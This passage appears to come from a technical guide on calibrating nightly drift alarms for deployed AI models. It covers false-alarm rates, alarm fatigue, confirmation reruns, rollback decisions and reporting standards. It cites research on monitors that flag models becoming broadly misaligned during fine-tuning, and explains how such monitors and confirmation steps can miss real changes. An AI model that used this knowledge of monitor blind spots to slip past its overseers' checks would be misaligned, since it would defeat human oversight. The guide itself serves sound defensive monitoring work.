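Adding the margin to the nightly threshold makes changes harder to detect. If a model with a 3-point rise must set off the alarm no more than once in 741 nights, the threshold has to be 20.5%. A 5-point rise would then set it off on only 1.4% of nights. It is better to keep the sensitive threshold for detecting changes and apply the margin when deciding how to respond to them.

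A single margin for all bad answers may also be too wide for the worst ones. Three more clumsy answers in 200 might be tolerable, but three more with dangerous medical advice would not be, so dangerous answers need a separate count and margin.

When the same limit defines both a dangerous model and an alarm, moving it changes which models count as missed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for models that become broadly harmful during fine-tuning. A saved version counts as dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers is above a limit, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate is above the same limit. The researchers compared limits using F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. A limit of 5% scored 93.6% and a limit of 6% scored 93.4%, and they chose 6% because it had a lower miss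 rate. But a version with a measured rate of 5.5% counts as dangerous under the first limit and safe under the second, so the lower miss rate doesn't show that the monitor would catch more of the same versions.

### When people stop answering alarms

The cost formula assumes that someone investigates every alarm. People who have answered many false alarms may answer the next one late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *KAISEN* describes this problem for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where false alerts lead to needless antibiotics and blood tests and can lead staff to override later alerts that are real. Missing a case is also very dangerous. *KAISEN* cites a study of septic shock in which each hour's delay in effective treatment was associated with about 7.6% lower survival. It therefore recommends comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. Alerts about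 patients likely to return to hospital within 30 days allow more false alarms, because case managers have days to deal with them.

*KAISEN* does not measure alarm fatigue, and hospital conditions only partly resemble those of AI monitoring. Sepsis alerts interrupt nurses and doctors who are already treating other patients. Operators of a single nightly three-sigma alarm get so few false alarms that they are more likely to forget how to respond than to tire of the alarms. Large monitoring systems are closer to the hospital case. Thirty measures checked every hour at two sigmas would give about 16 false alarms a day, and Singh found that a badly set detector can sound daily without any drift.

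Alarm fatigue can cancel the benefit of a sensitive threshold. On the first night of a 5-point rise, a two-sigma alarm is about three times as likely to sound as a three-sigma alarm. A team that properly investigates fewer than about a third of its two-sigma alarms will therefore find fewer of these rises that night than a team that investigates every three-sigma alarm.

Operators can test how well they respond to alarms by injecting a change without telling the person on duty, then recording how long that person takes to open the replies and whether they find the cause. They can also track the share of alarms that people close without reading any replies. If that share is growing, the threshold is too low for the staff available, even if it is the one the cost formula gives.

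### Warnings and confirmation runs

A detector can use a low threshold without giving people more work if the first response is automatic. In the nightly example, a score above 15% could trigger a warning that makes the program rerun all 200 questions. It would raise the alarm and call a person only if the second score was also above 15%.

Requiring two high scores reduces the false-alarm rate by a larger factor than the detection rate. If the two runs were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 2.3% to 0.05%, and the detection rate for a 5-point rise would fall from 50% to 25%. But two runs on the same night share the 1.3 points of night-to-night variation, so their scores have a correlation of 0.28. With that correlation, the false-alarm rate is 0.19% and the detection rate is 30%.

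The table gives average run lengths, assuming that different nights are independent.

| Rule | Nights between false alarms | Nights to detect a 5-point rise | Nights to detect a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 15% | 44 | 2 | 1.0 |
| One score above 17.5% | 741 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Above 15%, then again in a repeat the same night | 530 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Above 15% on two nights in a row | 2,000 | 6 | 2.1 |

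Repeating the questions on the same night nearly halves the time to detect a 5-point rise compared with the three-sigma rule, but causes slightly more false alarms. At the invented costs, this approach comes to about $950 a year, plus about eight unnecessary repeats. Waiting for a second night cuts false alarms to about one every five and a half years, which suits operators who don't need to catch one-night faults.

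The repeat test has to include all 200 questions. Suppose an unchanged model fails 35 of them by chance and the operators ask only those 35 again. If all the questions are equally hard, the model will fail only three or four the second time. A model whose true failure rate had risen to 15% would fail about five. Almost any alarm would look false, because the operators would be retesting only the questions the model had failed and would miss any new failures among the others.

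The operators also need to fix the number of repeats in advance. If they allow three repeats on later nights and dismiss the warning at the first score below 15%, a 5-point rise will produce scores of at least 15% on all four runs only 6% of the time.

A confirmation step can wrongly dismiss real changes. Pan and colleagues use an AI judge to check the cases that their toxicity classifier flags. On 200 cases that people also labeled, the judge missed 20 of the 102 they considered harmful and flagged 15 of the other 98. The classifier catches 81% of harmful cases at the chosen threshold. If the classifier's and judge's misses were independent, the two steps together would catch about 65%. Operators should therefore test the whole sequence, from the first warning to the final decision, with injected changes.

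### From an alarm to a rollback

After an alarm, the cheapest checks come first:

1. Save the night's full record and look for failed requests and truncated replies.
2. Ask all the questions again in fresh sessions, unless the warning rule has already done so.
3. Check the judge against the stored baseline replies.
4. Check the servers. Run the list at another hour or in another region, and read the provider's changelog and status page. For an open-weight model, run it through a second provider as well.
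5. Compare the marks question by question with the baseline to see which kinds of question got worse.
6. Decide whether to keep investigating, roll back or accept the change.

Repeating the test on another night can change the probabilities a great deal. If a 5-point rise begins on one night in 100, a score of 17.5% gives a 36% chance that the rise is real. A score of 16% the next night raises that chance to 90%, while a score of 11% lowers it to 14%. A low second score therefore doesn't rule out a rise, and the operators may want to watch the model for a few more nights.

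The rule for acting on a probability also applies to rollbacks. Suppose an unnecessary rollback costs $1,000 and leaving a real fault in place for another week costs $1,400. Rolling back is cheaper when the probability of a real change is above 1,000/2,400, or 42%. The operators would roll back after the second score of 16% and wait after the 11%. If the answers are dangerous or the score is extremely high, waiting is risky enough to justify rolling back before investigating.

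An alarm is more useful when there is an effective way to respond to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed robot attempts from saved points to see which could still succeed. In one set of 66 failures, 14 had a point from which continuing would succeed at least half the time. That number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery movement was also an option. In other settings the recovery movement made success less likely, so the response needs testing as much as the alarm does.

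People who rely on an API can undo changes to their own system prompt or settings, and can sometimes go back to an earlier dated version of the model. Otherwise, they need a second model or provider ready before the alarm sounds. For models that revise themselves, Sahoo and colleagues recommend saving a version at every cycle, logging every drift measurement and decision, and giving people a separate way to stop the process.

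### What to publish about a threshold

An outsider can learn very little from a threshold alone. *KAISEN* recommends publishing the average run length for an unchanged model alongside any detection rate. The table lists what else a reader would need, with values for the nightly example.

| What to report | Nightly example |
|---|---|
| Score and conditions | Share of unacceptable answers to 200 fixed questions, with the model's settings, judge and hour of the check |
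| Baseline | 28 nights with dates, mean 10%, sigma 2.5 points, and any excluded nights with reasons |
| Threshold | 17.5%, the exact count that triggers the alarm, and the date the operators fixed it |
| Number of measures and checks | One measure, once a night |
| False alarms for an unchanged model | One in 741 nights if the mean and sigma are exact, or about one in 300 allowing for a 28-night baseline |
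| Detection rate by kind and size of change | 16% a night for a 5-point rise and 84% for a 10-point rise on all kinds of question, with the number of test nights |
| Minimum detectable change | 9.6 points on a single night |
| Hardest change tested | Some questions get worse and equally many get better: 1% chance of an alarm within a week |
| Reasons for the choice | $400 per investigation, $200 per day undetected, one 5-point rise a year |
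| Tolerance margin | 3 points, with the reason for it |
| Response | Who investigates, how many repeats the rules allow, and when to roll back |
| Alarm history | Every alarm since the start, including dismissed ones, with the cause if known |

Readers should be able to tell which rates were counted and which were calculated from a formula. If the only test of false alarms was 28 quiet nights with no alarm, the count rules out only rates above about 10% a night. The figure of one in 741 then depends on assuming a normal distribution. The alarm history is the best check on that figure, provided operators also record the changes they learned about from users rather than from the alarm.
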